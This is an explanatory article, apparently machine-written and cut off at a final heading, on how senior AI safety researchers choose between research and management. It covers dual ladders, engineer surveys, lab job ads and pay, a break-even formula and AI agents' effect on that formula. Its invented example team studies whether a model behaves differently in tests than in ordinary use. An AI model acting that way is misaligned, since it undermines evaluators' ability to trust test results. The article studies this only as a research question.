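# Research or management: how senior AI safety researchers choose between the two tracks

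## What the two tracks are

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. An employer may ask a researcher with a strong record in this work to run a team. Researchers who accept have less time for their own experiments because they spend it planning other people's projects, interviewing candidates and supporting colleagues through difficult periods. If they decline, the team may get a less experienced head or never form.

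The terms "research" and "management" cover three roles. An *individual contributor* (IC) mainly does their own technical work and formally manages no one. A *people manager* is responsible for other people's hiring, performance, careers and day-to-day support. A *research lead* sets a team's scientific direction and may or may not manage its members.

Usage in the field is looser. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a research lead as someone who proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction, while a contributor focuses on carrying out the research. This definition of a lead combines two jobs. One is deciding what the team should study, which takes scientific judgement. The other is deciding whether a team member deserves a promotion or would do better on another project, which takes knowledge of that person. One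 employee can do both jobs, but an organisation can also split them between two people.

### A week on one team

The table shows an invented but plausible forty-hour week for one person in each role on a fictional evaluations team at an AI lab. The team of eight has six individual contributors, a research lead without direct reports and a people manager. They want to find out whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

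| Hours per week | Individual contributor | Research lead | People manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Reviewing results | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Planning | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Hiring | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Assessing performance and supporting staff | 0 | 1 | 14 |

The contributor spends Monday and Tuesday writing two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like a customer's request. By Wednesday the model has completed both, and the results differ by six percentage points. On Thursday the contributor finds that about half of the difference comes from an accidental formatting change between the versions, and starts again.

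A month ago, the research lead chose this question over two others. This week, the lead reads a few hundred of the model's answers, asks for the comparison that reveals the formatting fault, and decides whether a three-point gap justifies another month of the team's time. That leaves the lead one day for a small experiment of their own.

Meanwhile the people manager meets each contributor for half an hour, interviews two candidates, writes a six-month performance review and argues with another team over computing time. The manager also reads results, mostly to learn who is stuck. One contributor has finished nothing since spring, and the manager discovers that nobody told them which of their two projects took priority.

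One person who took both posts would need to work 72 hours a week, 32 on the lead's work apart from experiments and 40 on the manager's. They would immediately drop the day of experiments, and probably the careful reading of results next, because interviews have fixed times and reading transcripts doesn't. The total would be lower with two direct reports instead of six.

Splitting the posts has its own drawbacks. A lead without reports has no formal power to hire or reward good work, and must persuade the manager whenever scientific and staffing priorities conflict, for instance when the lead wants to drop a project that someone's promotion case depends on. A researcher who refuses direct reports to keep running experiments may also still have to give up most of them. 80,000 Hours advises that lead roles in empirical safety work involve less programming and require more theoretical understanding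 and "research taste", the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

### The dual ladder

Industrial laboratories had this problem long before AI labs existed. In most firms, the best pay, status and influence went to people who took on managerial responsibility, as Katz, Tushman and Allen explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (1990). Engineers and scientists who wanted any of these felt pressure to accept administrative jobs that did not interest them. The firm then lost their technical work, and those whose skills did not carry over became bad managers.

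The remedy was the dual ladder, a promotion system with parallel technical and managerial ranks, in which firms promise equal pay and standing at equivalent levels. A good chemist could keep being promoted without leaving chemistry. In 1990, Katz and colleagues wrote that the system had begun more than forty years earlier. In IRI's *Community Forum*, a discussion among leaders of industrial research, a contributor from Kraft Foods reported that the company had run a dual ladder for more than 30 years.

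Software companies adopted the two tracks later, at least publicly. Camille Fournier published the engineering ladder of Rent the Runway, a clothing-rental company, in March 2015. In Elided Branches' *10 Years of Engineering Ladders* (2025), she recalls that it was one of the first public ladders to distinguish clearly between management and individual contributor (IC) levels. Outsiders cannot always see such ranks, since Anthropic and OpenAI give people of very different seniority the same title, member of technical staff.

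Firms have often failed to keep the promise of equality between the two tracks, and Katz and colleagues draw on earlier literature to list how. A managerial promotion usually brings more subordinates, and so more means to get things done, whereas a technical promotion brings freedom to pursue one's own interests, often at the expense of influence. Committees justify technical promotions by past work but discuss managerial ones in terms of the candidate's potential. Over time, some firms also start giving technical positions to unsuccessful managers, or as a consolation to people passed over for management. A capable engineer may then take a technical promotion as a sign of being "not good enough to be a manager".

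A top technical title can also come to suggest that its holder no longer needs to contribute. Art Chester, a former head of research at Hughes Electronics, wrote in the IRI forum that this had happened to the title "Fellow" at some companies, and that Hughes avoided it for that reason. Other firms introduced peer review to protect the technical ranks, and one large company gave those at the top of its technical ladder the title of vice president.

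### What engineers said they wanted

A dual ladder is based on the assumption that technical people want promotion and only need a ladder of their own. Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz of MIT's Sloan School of Management checked this by asking them. Their study, *The dual ladder*, was first a working paper (Allen and Katz, 1985) and appeared in *R&D Management* in 1986 with the subtitle "motivational solution or managerial delusion?"

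*Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006), a Runtime Log blog post about the study, reproduces the question. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like their career to be a progression up the technical ladder, a progression up the managerial ladder, or the chance to work on the challenging projects that interested them most, "irrespective of promotion". Of the respondents, 45.8 per cent preferred the projects, 32.6 per cent preferred management, and 21.6 per cent preferred the technical ladder, which firms had built for them.

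Accounts of the sample differ. Runtime Log reports 2,157 managers and engineers in nine major US organisations, while the abstract of Allen and Katz's 1986 version reports nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists, also in nine organisations. The smaller number may leave out people who gave two options the same top rating, though this is a guess. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare that cite Allen and Katz show ten organisations and shares of 32, 20 and 48 per cent, so the result changes little whichever count is right.

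The wording of the question is a bigger worry. It makes "challenging and exciting" work of one's own choosing sound more attractive than a bare "progression", and an engineer could have both by climbing the technical ladder and working on absorbing projects along the way. The survey is good evidence that rank alone does not satisfy many engineers, but weaker evidence that they would turn down a promotion.

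Preferences also varied with age. Older respondents overwhelmingly chose projects, and interest in both ladders fell steadily with each older age group. If people lose interest as they age, the staff an employer most wants to promote are the least interested in promotion. But Allen and Katz (1991) acknowledge in *The treble ladder revisited* that the survey, which was taken at a single point in time, could not show whether engineers lose interest with age or the older generation had always been less interested.

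Later researchers asked other groups about similar choices. *Exploring the Career Issue of Technical People, Especially the Project-oriented* (Yeh) adapted the question in the late 1990s for engineers at nine high-technology firms in Taiwan and added an "undecided" option. *R&D Personnel Career Routes* (Bigliardi and Ivo Dormio, 2009) surveyed research staff at food machinery makers in northern Italy and counted those with a clear preference.

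| Survey | Respondents | Management | Technical ladder | Projects | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Katz | Engineers and scientists, US | 32.6% | 21.6% | 45.8% | not reported |
| Yeh | 205 engineers, Taiwan | 20% | 43% | 10% | 26% |
| Bigliardi and Ivo Dormio | 139 R&D staff, Italy | 24.5% | 61.5% | 14% | not counted |

In the later Taiwanese and Italian surveys, however, the technical ladder was the most popular of the three careers and projects were the least popular. Youth might explain the Taiwanese answers, since the average respondent was under 30, but the Italians averaged 42.5. Yeh points instead to conditions in Taiwan, where firms encouraged research less and even technical posts included administration. The earlier results collected in the same report also vary. Projects were the choice of 58 per cent of respondents in another American survey and 45 per cent in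 an Australian one, but only 20 per cent of British software developers, 46 per cent of whom preferred management.

Management did not win a majority in any of these surveys. This finding can be applied to an AI research laboratory, but cautiously, because food machinery is a very different field. It matters to employers because people notice when they end up on the wrong track. *Technical and Managerial Career Paths* (Hesketh, Gardner and Lissner, 1992), the Australian survey, found that senior staff's actual careers matched their preferences poorly, and that those with worse matches were less satisfied.

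Preference is only part of what decides a career. Katz and colleagues recorded who talked to whom among the 345 technical staff of a large research and engineering facility, then returned five years later to see who had been promoted. Some supervisors were "gatekeepers", people with unusually wide contacts both inside their department and outside the firm. Among younger engineers, 7 of the 17 who had worked for a gatekeeper had become managers, compared with 7 of the 46 who had not. Of the 24 engineers whose supervisors rose on the technical ladder, 10 did so too, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of everyone else.

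These are small numbers from a single site, and supervisors may have picked subordinates who resembled them. Still, all but one of the gatekeeping supervisors who moved up went into management, taking their connections with them. An organisation that wants its technical track to have influence would need to keep some of its best-connected researchers on it. Contact also seems to matter for the quality of the work. Among the 18 engineers promoted on the technical ladder, those who had talked most with other parts of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing, tended to get the best ratings from senior managers five years later (correlation 0.66).

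### What differs in AI safety

Unlike the firms in these studies, AI safety has not had decades of practice in turning researchers into managers. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2022 only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). That headcount is out of date, but it implies that at most roughly 300 people now have more than about four years' experience of such work. Some talented people have moved into the field from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Newcomers need direction, and 80,000 Hours cites a shortage of managers as a reason why jobs in the field are hard to get. A safety researcher is therefore likely to be asked to run a team early, perhaps without ever having worked for an experienced research manager.

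The scientific half of the job is also unusually uncertain. Researchers disagree strongly about which approaches to safety will work, and some believe that certain approaches increase the danger. A lead who picks the wrong question can waste a year of the whole team's work, and has no established practice to check the choice against.

Many in the field also consider the work urgent, because they expect very powerful systems to arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Urgency can be a reason to stay in research, because an experiment may give an answer within weeks, while a new colleague may need months of attention before producing anything. It can also be a reason to move into management, if three such colleagues would soon get more good work done than their manager could alone. 80,000 Hours judges that research lead roles probably have more impact in general, but that a person's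 fit for the role matters more than the role itself. The engineers in the surveys were asked what they would like, but a researcher who entered the field to reduce a danger also has to ask which job would reduce it more.

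## Finding out what a senior post involves

Before comparing the two tracks, a researcher needs to know which one a particular post is on. The job title often doesn't show this, because AI labs use the same titles for people with very different duties. Advertisements are more useful because they list duties, experience and pay, but the research group Epoch AI cautions that they describe the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff. A candidate can learn some important things, such as who decides when a project ends, only by asking.

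### One title for many jobs

Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles, found that 33 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 30 per cent of OpenAI's and 75 per cent of those at Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company, hold the title "member of technical staff" (Dunham, 2026, *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*). Older technology firms also use the title, but almost always with a rank in front, such as "principal member of technical staff" at Oracle. The AI labs leave the rank out, and Revelio's economist Caelan Wilkie-Rogers told Dunham that a person's title does not confer their seniority. The people the labs hire under the title come from internships, mid-level jobs and even director posts.

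OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the vague job title in 2023 by saying the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to Business Insider's *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. That reason has little to do with rank. Wilkie-Rogers guesses that the labs may also want a culture that plays down individual status, and that a vague title makes it harder for rival recruiters to see what someone does.

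Two executives who took the title "member of technical staff" in 2026 ended up in quite different jobs, though neither is a safety researcher. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had been Anthropic's chief product officer for about two years when he moved in January to Labs, its team for experimental products. Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, reported that Krieger would become "simply a member of technical staff", report to the company's president and co-lead the team. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Labs*, gave no new title and described him as joining "to build alongside Ben Mann". Webex's event page, *Enterprise & AI*, lists him as "Lead of Anthropic Labs", but his biography there still calls him chief product officer. Anyone who saw only his official title might have concluded that Krieger had stopped leading people.

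Peter Bailis spent less than a year as chief technology officer of Workday, a business software company with about 18,000 employees. In March 2026 Anthropic hired him to work on reinforcement learning engineering; reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding good outputs. The Next Web's *Workday's CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role* describes the job as an individual contributor post, with less institutional authority than his old one but direct access to the models and to decisions about training. This is a journalist's description, and Bailis did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment. If it is right, Anthropic employs one former executive who helps run a group and another who does his own technical work, both as members of technical staff.

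### The ranks behind the title

Companies that give junior and senior staff the same title can still rank them. Anthropic wrote in a 2024 job advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, that pay would depend partly on "where you place on our internal performance ladders". It used the same sentence in *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, so the ladders covered individual contributors as well as managers. By June 2026, Anthropic's advertisements linked the required years of experience to an "internal job level". Wilkie-Rogers understands, from conversations with people at Anthropic, that employees still have levels and pay bands.

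Public documents occasionally include a rank. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for a *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, and "staff" is a senior technical rank at many software companies. But none of these documents gives the number of levels or the duties at each one, or shows whether the technical ranks go as high as the managerial ones.

OpenAI's advertisements are even less informative. *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* mentions a "senior" scientist in the text but has no rank in the title. The titles of OpenAI's safety posts don't include a rank either. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an archive of job postings, lists "Researcher, Alignment", open for two years by August 2026, and "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training", open for more than three. A post that stays open so long is probably a standing invitation to people of several ranks.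 The range of pay also suggests that one title covers several ranks. Business Insider found in visa filings from 2025 that OpenAI's members of technical staff could earn from $210,000 to $530,000.

Researchers at Google DeepMind often give a rank in their public biographies, such as "senior" or "staff" research scientist. The rank indicates their standing in the company, but a staff research scientist may have several direct reports or none.

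### A manager and a research lead on one team

Anthropic's interpretability team is an unusually clear public example of how a lab can divide senior work. In the 2024 advertisement, the company said the team's three subteams needed research and engineering expertise and, as they grew, project and people management. It considered this "too much for one person to sustainably lead" on larger teams, so it preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager, who would normally look after people and projects.

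Anthropic later changed the post's title to research manager. One version of the job ad, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, was for two managers to work with the technical leads. The version online in January 2026, *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, differs from the original in several ways.

| | 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's partner | Technical research lead | "Individual contributor research lead" |
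| Scientific direction | Not mainly the manager's job; the manager helps to set priorities | The manager works on it with the lead |
| Other duties | Coaching, recruiting, improving research reviews and other processes, reporting to other teams | The same, plus overseeing execution, setting standards for speed and quality, and keeping a deep understanding of the technical work |
| Management experience | At least 2 years | At least "2-5 years", with a record of leading highly technical teams |
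| Technical experience | A year or more is an advantage | A background in machine learning, AI or a related field |

The new wording makes the lead's position clearer, because an "individual contributor research lead" has no direct reports. A researcher in that post can therefore shape a team's science without joining the management track. The company names Chris Olah, one of its co-founders, as the interpretability team's research lead. However, none of these advertisements is for the lead's job, so an outsider who wanted it would have had to apply to be a manager or a researcher.

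For the lead, the main benefit of pairing is time. In the invented week described earlier, one person doing both jobs needed 72 hours. Pairing also makes the manager easier to find, since the employer no longer needs someone who is both an excellent scientist and an experienced manager. In 2024 Anthropic was willing to consider managers who had never worked on interpretability if they were motivated to learn about it.

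That openness is risky because a manager who cannot judge the science has to assess researchers by what is easy to see. Suppose someone spends four months on an experiment that finds nothing. The research lead values the result because it rules out a popular idea, but the manager, who writes the performance review, sees four months without progress. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". A researcher can rely on this only if the lead's opinion counts in the review. By 2026 Anthropic was asking managers for a technical background, perhaps because it had run into this problem or just because it had better applicants to choose from.

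Authority can also become less clear when the two jobs overlap. In 2024 the manager was not primarily responsible for direction. Under the later wording, the manager and the lead work together on direction, planning, hiring and people development, and the advertisement contains no rule for settling disagreements between them. If the lead asks for another month of checks but the manager has promised another team results by Friday, team members need to know whose request comes first.

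Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had "seen other splits work successfully", but it gave no examples, and a company recruiting managers has an incentive to sound optimistic. A candidate can get better evidence by speaking separately to a manager, a research lead and a researcher who have worked in the same arrangement, and asking each who made the last difficult decision. If their answers differ, it may be unclear who has the authority to decide.

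### What the two jobs pay

Pay can show whether an employer values the two tracks equally. Anthropic advertised these annual salaries, before equity, for its interpretability team.

| Post | Date | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | 2024 | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Research manager | January 2026 | $340,000–$425,000 |
| Research manager | June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Research scientist | June 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |
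| Research engineer | June 2026 | $315,000–$560,000 |

In these advertisements, from June 2026, the salary ranges for managers and research scientists started at the same figure, but the top of the scientists' range was 70 per cent higher. The top of the range for research engineers was also higher than the managers'. The usual complaint about dual ladders is the opposite, that firms reserve the best pay for managers. Job boards can obscure this difference in pay. Built In, which carried both the manager's and the scientist's advertisements, labelled the manager's post "senior level" and the scientist's "mid level".

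The scientist's advertisement probably covers many internal levels, from recent PhDs to leading figures in the field, while the manager's may cover only a few. The comparison shows that Anthropic will pay some individual contributors more than it offers these managers, but not that a particular researcher would lose money by moving into management. The table also omits the company's most senior managers. Equity matters too, since Anthropic called it "a major component" of total pay in 2024.

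Advertisements from other teams are more mixed. In January 2026 Anthropic offered at least $340,000 for research on reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. That was also the manager's minimum salary. Another Anthropic research post, which called for some familiarity with safety research, paid $315,000 to $340,000, so its maximum equalled the manager's minimum. In late 2026 Anthropic (2026) invited professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers to spend six weeks to six months on AI research under a mentor. It offered these residents the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for work without any management duties.

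Vacancies also favoured research. In the January 2026 version of the manager's advertisement, Anthropic said it had no research manager posts open on the interpretability team and encouraged people to apply as researchers or engineers instead. The note was still there in June, and in a copy that a job board listed on 21 July. In September the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed the post only as an expression of interest, at the June salary. Anthropic may have been promoting managers from within, which would not show up in advertisements. An outside researcher who wanted to manage on this team would probably have had to join as an individual contributor first, with no guarantee of a later move.

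### Questions to ask before accepting

A candidate can tell whether most posts are research or management by asking who writes the team's performance reviews and who chooses its research questions. The word "leads" in a description is not enough to tell. For example, Anthropic's residency announcement lists researchers who lead its alignment teams, but it doesn't specify whether they manage the members.

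General questions tend to get general answers, so it helps to ask about recent events.

- Who sets the direction? Ask which project the team dropped most recently, and who decided. Direction can change a great deal after someone joins. Anthropic's interpretability team long concentrated on fully explaining how neural networks work, but over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A new research lead should find out whether they would make such a decision or only carry it out.

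- Who allocates computing power? A lead who can choose a question but not obtain the computing time to answer it has little real control. Anthropic promises its residents a dedicated budget for their projects, and a candidate for a permanent post can ask for the same. It is also worth asking what happened the last time two teams wanted the same machines.

- Who assesses performance? On a paired team, ask who wrote the most recent review and whether the other partner read it first. The candidate should also ask who will review their own work, and whether that person can tell a sound negative result from a failed project.

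- How many direct reports will there be, now and in a year? Neither version of Anthropic's manager advertisement gives a number, though both describe a fast-growing team. In the invented week, assessing and supporting six people took 14 hours. At the same rate, ten people would take about 23.

- What share of the week is left for research? The candidate and the employer may mean different things by the word. The research lead in the invented team spent 14 hours reviewing other people's results and only 8 running experiments, and an employer could fairly describe all 22 as research. The best guide is the current holder's calendar for the past month, or the date of their last experiment.

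Even accurate answers can go out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A new boss may not honour a verbal promise made by the previous one. A researcher who would turn the job down without a particular condition, such as one day a week for experiments, should ask to have it in the written offer.

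## Estimating where a senior researcher adds more

Once candidates know what a management post involves, they can estimate whether taking it would lead to more useful research than continuing their own experiments. Much depends on what would happen if they refused. If the team could find another good supervisor within a month, the candidate would add little by managing. Managing may add more than any experiment they could run themselves if five junior researchers would otherwise spend the year without direction, or if the team could not hire them at all.

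### How scarce supervisors are

Much of the public evidence comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username) spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted researchers into "iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; "connectors", who develop new ideas that link theory and experiment; and "amplifiers", who understand the research well enough to do it but are best at communication and at managing people and projects.

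| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Only the growing organisations put amplifiers first, and their need for them became strong at around 20 staff. Smaller organisations were usually short of money and had founders who could manage people themselves.

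The study by yams and colleagues began as a check on the common claim that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of research leadership, which they found "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than original ideas. Several employers had noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they looked for good collaborators with some knowledge of AI safety. Organisations often hired such people from outside the field. A senior researcher who takes a management post out of duty may therefore be doing a job that someone else could do equally well.

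The table can make labs' need for managers look smaller than it was. One reader objected that in April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had called managers its most important hire. A co-author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers, so employers need fewer managers. Many interviewees had said they wanted something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them". Such an employer wants more experimenters than managers, but can't take on the experimenters without the managers. Needs may also change. By January 2026, the same team was inviting only expressions of interest in its advertisement for managers.

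In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found a shortage of experienced people who could supervise and develop junior researchers. Even organisations with enough money struggled to take on juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few well, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented it. A researcher who becomes a manager at one of these doesn't enable it to hire more people, and probably takes over people who already have a supervisor.

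John Teichman, who conducted all the later interviews, presents the result as a collection of impressions, not a quantitative study. The write-up has no count of interviewees who reported a shortage. MATS trains people for these jobs and asked for donations at the end of both reports, so it benefits if readers believe employers need more trained researchers. But a shortage of supervisors is not an especially convenient finding for a programme with many junior fellows, which makes it a little more credible.

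Neither study can show whether a particular team is short of supervisors. A candidate can ask the employer who would supervise the team if they declined, and whether any approved posts are unfilled because no one is available to supervise the new hires.

### A break-even test

A rough test puts both options into the same unit, hours of a senior researcher's own work. Managing gets more research done when

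n × g > F + n × c

Here n is the number of direct reports and g is the weekly supervision gain, the extra useful research each report produces because this particular person supervises them. F is the weekly time that management takes regardless of team size, such as for planning and hiring. Each report takes a further c hours for meetings, reading drafts and so on. The right-hand side is the research time the manager gives up.

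In an invented example, a manager with five reports spends 10 hours a week on fixed duties and 4 on each person, giving up 30 hours of research. Managing adds more only if each report gains the equivalent of more than 6 hours of senior research a week. If a junior's unsupervised week is worth 12 senior hours and good supervision raises the junior's output by 50%, the gain is exactly 6 hours and the two options tie.

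The table changes the number of reports and the gain, and keeps F at 10 and c at 4. All the inputs are invented.

| Situation | n | g | Total gain | Total cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reports | 5 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Three reports | 3 | 6 | 18 | 22 | −4 |
| Seven reports | 7 | 6 | 42 | 38 | +4 |
| Seven reports, each getting poorer supervision | 7 | 5 | 35 | 38 | −3 |
| Five reports, another good supervisor available | 5 | 3 | 15 | 30 | −15 |
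| Five reports the team could not otherwise hire | 5 | 9 | 45 | 30 | +15 |

Managing a small team is a poor use of a senior researcher's time because the fixed 10 hours a week of management benefit only a few people. On a larger team those hours benefit more people, but eventually the manager has too little attention for each one, and managing seven people already takes 38 hours a week.

When another good supervisor is available, most of the juniors' improvement would happen anyway, and the gain from this manager falls to 3 hours. Each report then takes more of the manager's time than they gain, so managing loses time overall at any team size, and the loss grows with each person added.

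The last row is based on a guess that a manager is responsible for about half of a team's output. The guess came from the co-author who replied about Anthropic, and it applies only if the employer could not otherwise have hired those people and can now find them. In this example a supervised junior produces 18 hours' worth a week, so the manager's half is 9. The guess may be too high, because a junior whom one team can't take might do useful safety work elsewhere.

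The hardest number to estimate is g, which neither round of interviews measured. A researcher who has mentored people can start estimating it from specific occasions when they helped. Stopping a flawed experiment after one week instead of four saves a junior three weeks, or 36 senior hours if each junior week counts as 12. One such catch per report every six weeks would by itself gain 6 senior hours a week, as long as nobody else would have noticed the flaw.

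Research leads without direct reports can use the same test, counting the people they direct and leaving out the time for hiring and performance reviews. If a lead and a people manager share a team, neither should claim the whole gain.

### Skill at managing

The test is only as accurate as the candidate's guess about their own ability to manage, and a strong research record is weak evidence of that ability. Better data exists on salespeople, whose work is easier to measure. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) examined the records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. They define the Peter Principle as firms promoting people who excel in their current jobs at the expense of those who would make the best managers.

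To isolate a manager's effect, the study compared the same salespeople's results under different managers, after allowing for the whole firm's performance that month. A manager who inherited a strong team therefore got no credit for it. Workers with twice the sales were 32 per cent more likely to be promoted. But among those who became managers, having twice the earlier sales was associated with a 6.1 per cent fall in each subordinate's sales.

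That second estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it was slightly larger and statistically stronger for managers who took over people they had not worked with before. Poor sellers who are promoted anyway presumably have other strengths, which alone could produce the pattern. Benson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who became managers only because their firm was promoting many workers that month, and found that the better sellers among them also made worse managers.

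Firms may still have good reason to promote their top sellers, since the prospect of promotion motivates everyone else. But in the researchers' model, promoting only for management ability raised average managerial quality by 30 per cent. Workers who had shared more of their sales with colleagues tended to manage better, but firms did not consistently promote them.

Benson and colleagues name science among the fields where the same problem could arise, because the skills needed at one rank may differ from those needed at the next. But a sales manager mostly coaches, plans and monitors, whereas someone who manages researchers and also directs their science still uses the judgement that made their own research good. The sales result therefore probably applies better to someone who only manages people than to someone who also directs research.

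Even a small effect could change the decision. If the 6.1 per cent loss applied to the invented team, each report's 18 hours of output would fall by about 1.1. The gain from supervising each report would drop from 6 hours to 4.9, and the tie would become a loss of 5.5 hours a week. Before accepting a permanent post, a researcher could supervise one or two people for a few months, then ask them and a colleague who saw the work what changed.

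### Future supervisors and influence

The test counts only the research a team does now. Some of the people a manager supervises will later supervise others, and training them may be the most valuable thing a manager does where supervisors are scarce. If good training makes one person ready to lead a team two years sooner, and that team produces a net gain of 15 hours a week, as in the table's last row, the gain over two years of 46 working weeks is 1,380 hours. This is as much research time as the manager of five gives up in a year.

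The benefits of training researchers come late, and some trainees will leave the field before then. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within two or three years should give these benefits little weight.

A manager may also influence a lab's decisions, such as how much computing power safety work receives or whether a model is ready for release. One good decision of this kind could matter more than years of experiments. But a senior post doesn't guarantee influence. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research.

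This is one person's account of a dispute with an employer, and the team might have received even less without a prominent leader. Still, it shows that the gain from supervision depends on resources as well as on the supervisor. If researchers spend a third of their time waiting for machines, a gain of 6 hours could easily become 4. A candidate who values a post mainly for its influence could ask for examples of decisions that its previous holder changed.

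### How AI agents change the estimate

AI agents, which can carry out tasks of many steps with little help, affect both sides of the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may not be the only cause, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned what to delegate.

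More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Someone working this way sets tasks, checks results and decides what to try next, much as the research lead in the invented example did for six colleagues. Directing agents is supervision, so researchers who decline direct reports can no longer avoid supervising, but they do avoid interviews, performance reviews and responsibility for other people's careers.

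A senior researcher who declines to manage a team of five can still get help from AI agents, and some would prefer it. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This may overstate their preference for agents, because the choice was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells them. OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

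Agents also cost money. The median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days, which is more than the bottom of Anthropic's salary range for a research scientist. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but a team leader may still have to choose between more agents and another junior.

Whether agents strengthen the case for research or for management depends on whether senior or junior researchers gain more from them. If agents double the output of both groups, the test doesn't change, because a junior's week is still worth 12 senior hours. If seniors gain more, a junior's week is worth fewer than 12 senior hours, and the case for management is weaker.

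Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Suppose agents make a senior researcher 2.5 times as productive and a junior only 1.5 times. The junior's week is then worth 7.2 senior hours instead of 12. Supervision that makes the junior 50% more productive now gains 3.6 senior hours, so supervising five reports gains 18 hours but takes 30.

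The size of these effects is uncertain. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value they created with AI (METR, 2026). Their average answer was around twice as much, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). But people are bad at judging this. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

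Kwa's own estimate, in a note from July, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. More code doesn't mean equally more research, since coding is only part of the job. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to around 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may produce code that they barely need. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

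The formula also leads to the opposite conclusion from the MATS interviews. A junior who used to spend 70 per cent of the week coding would become 4.3 times as productive, and a senior who spent 30 per cent only 1.9 times. A junior's week would then be worth about 27 senior hours, and managing five of them would easily be worth the time. But the calculation assumes that a junior's extra code is as good as a senior's, which the interviewees doubted. Anthropic, whom Kwa quotes, also found that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. A manager can check which effect is stronger on their own team by looking at how much of the juniors' agent-written work passes review.

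There may also be fewer juniors to manage. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more with the research taste to direct AI systems. On the invented figures, a manager with only three reports would need to gain more than 7.3 hours from each, compared with 6 on a team of five. The larger gain might be achievable, because juniors who leave most of the coding to agents have fewer chances to develop judgement through their own mistakes and may need to learn more of it from a supervisor.

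## Changing tracks and changing back

Researchers can choose the wrong track even after careful thought, so it matters how easily they can change back. John Schulman, Neel Nanda and Ajeya Cotra have each moved towards or away from leading other people, and have spoken publicly about it. Their accounts can show how researchers change tracks but not how often the change works out, because all three are well known and people whose moves ended badly are probably less willing to give interviews about them.

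### Stepping back from leadership

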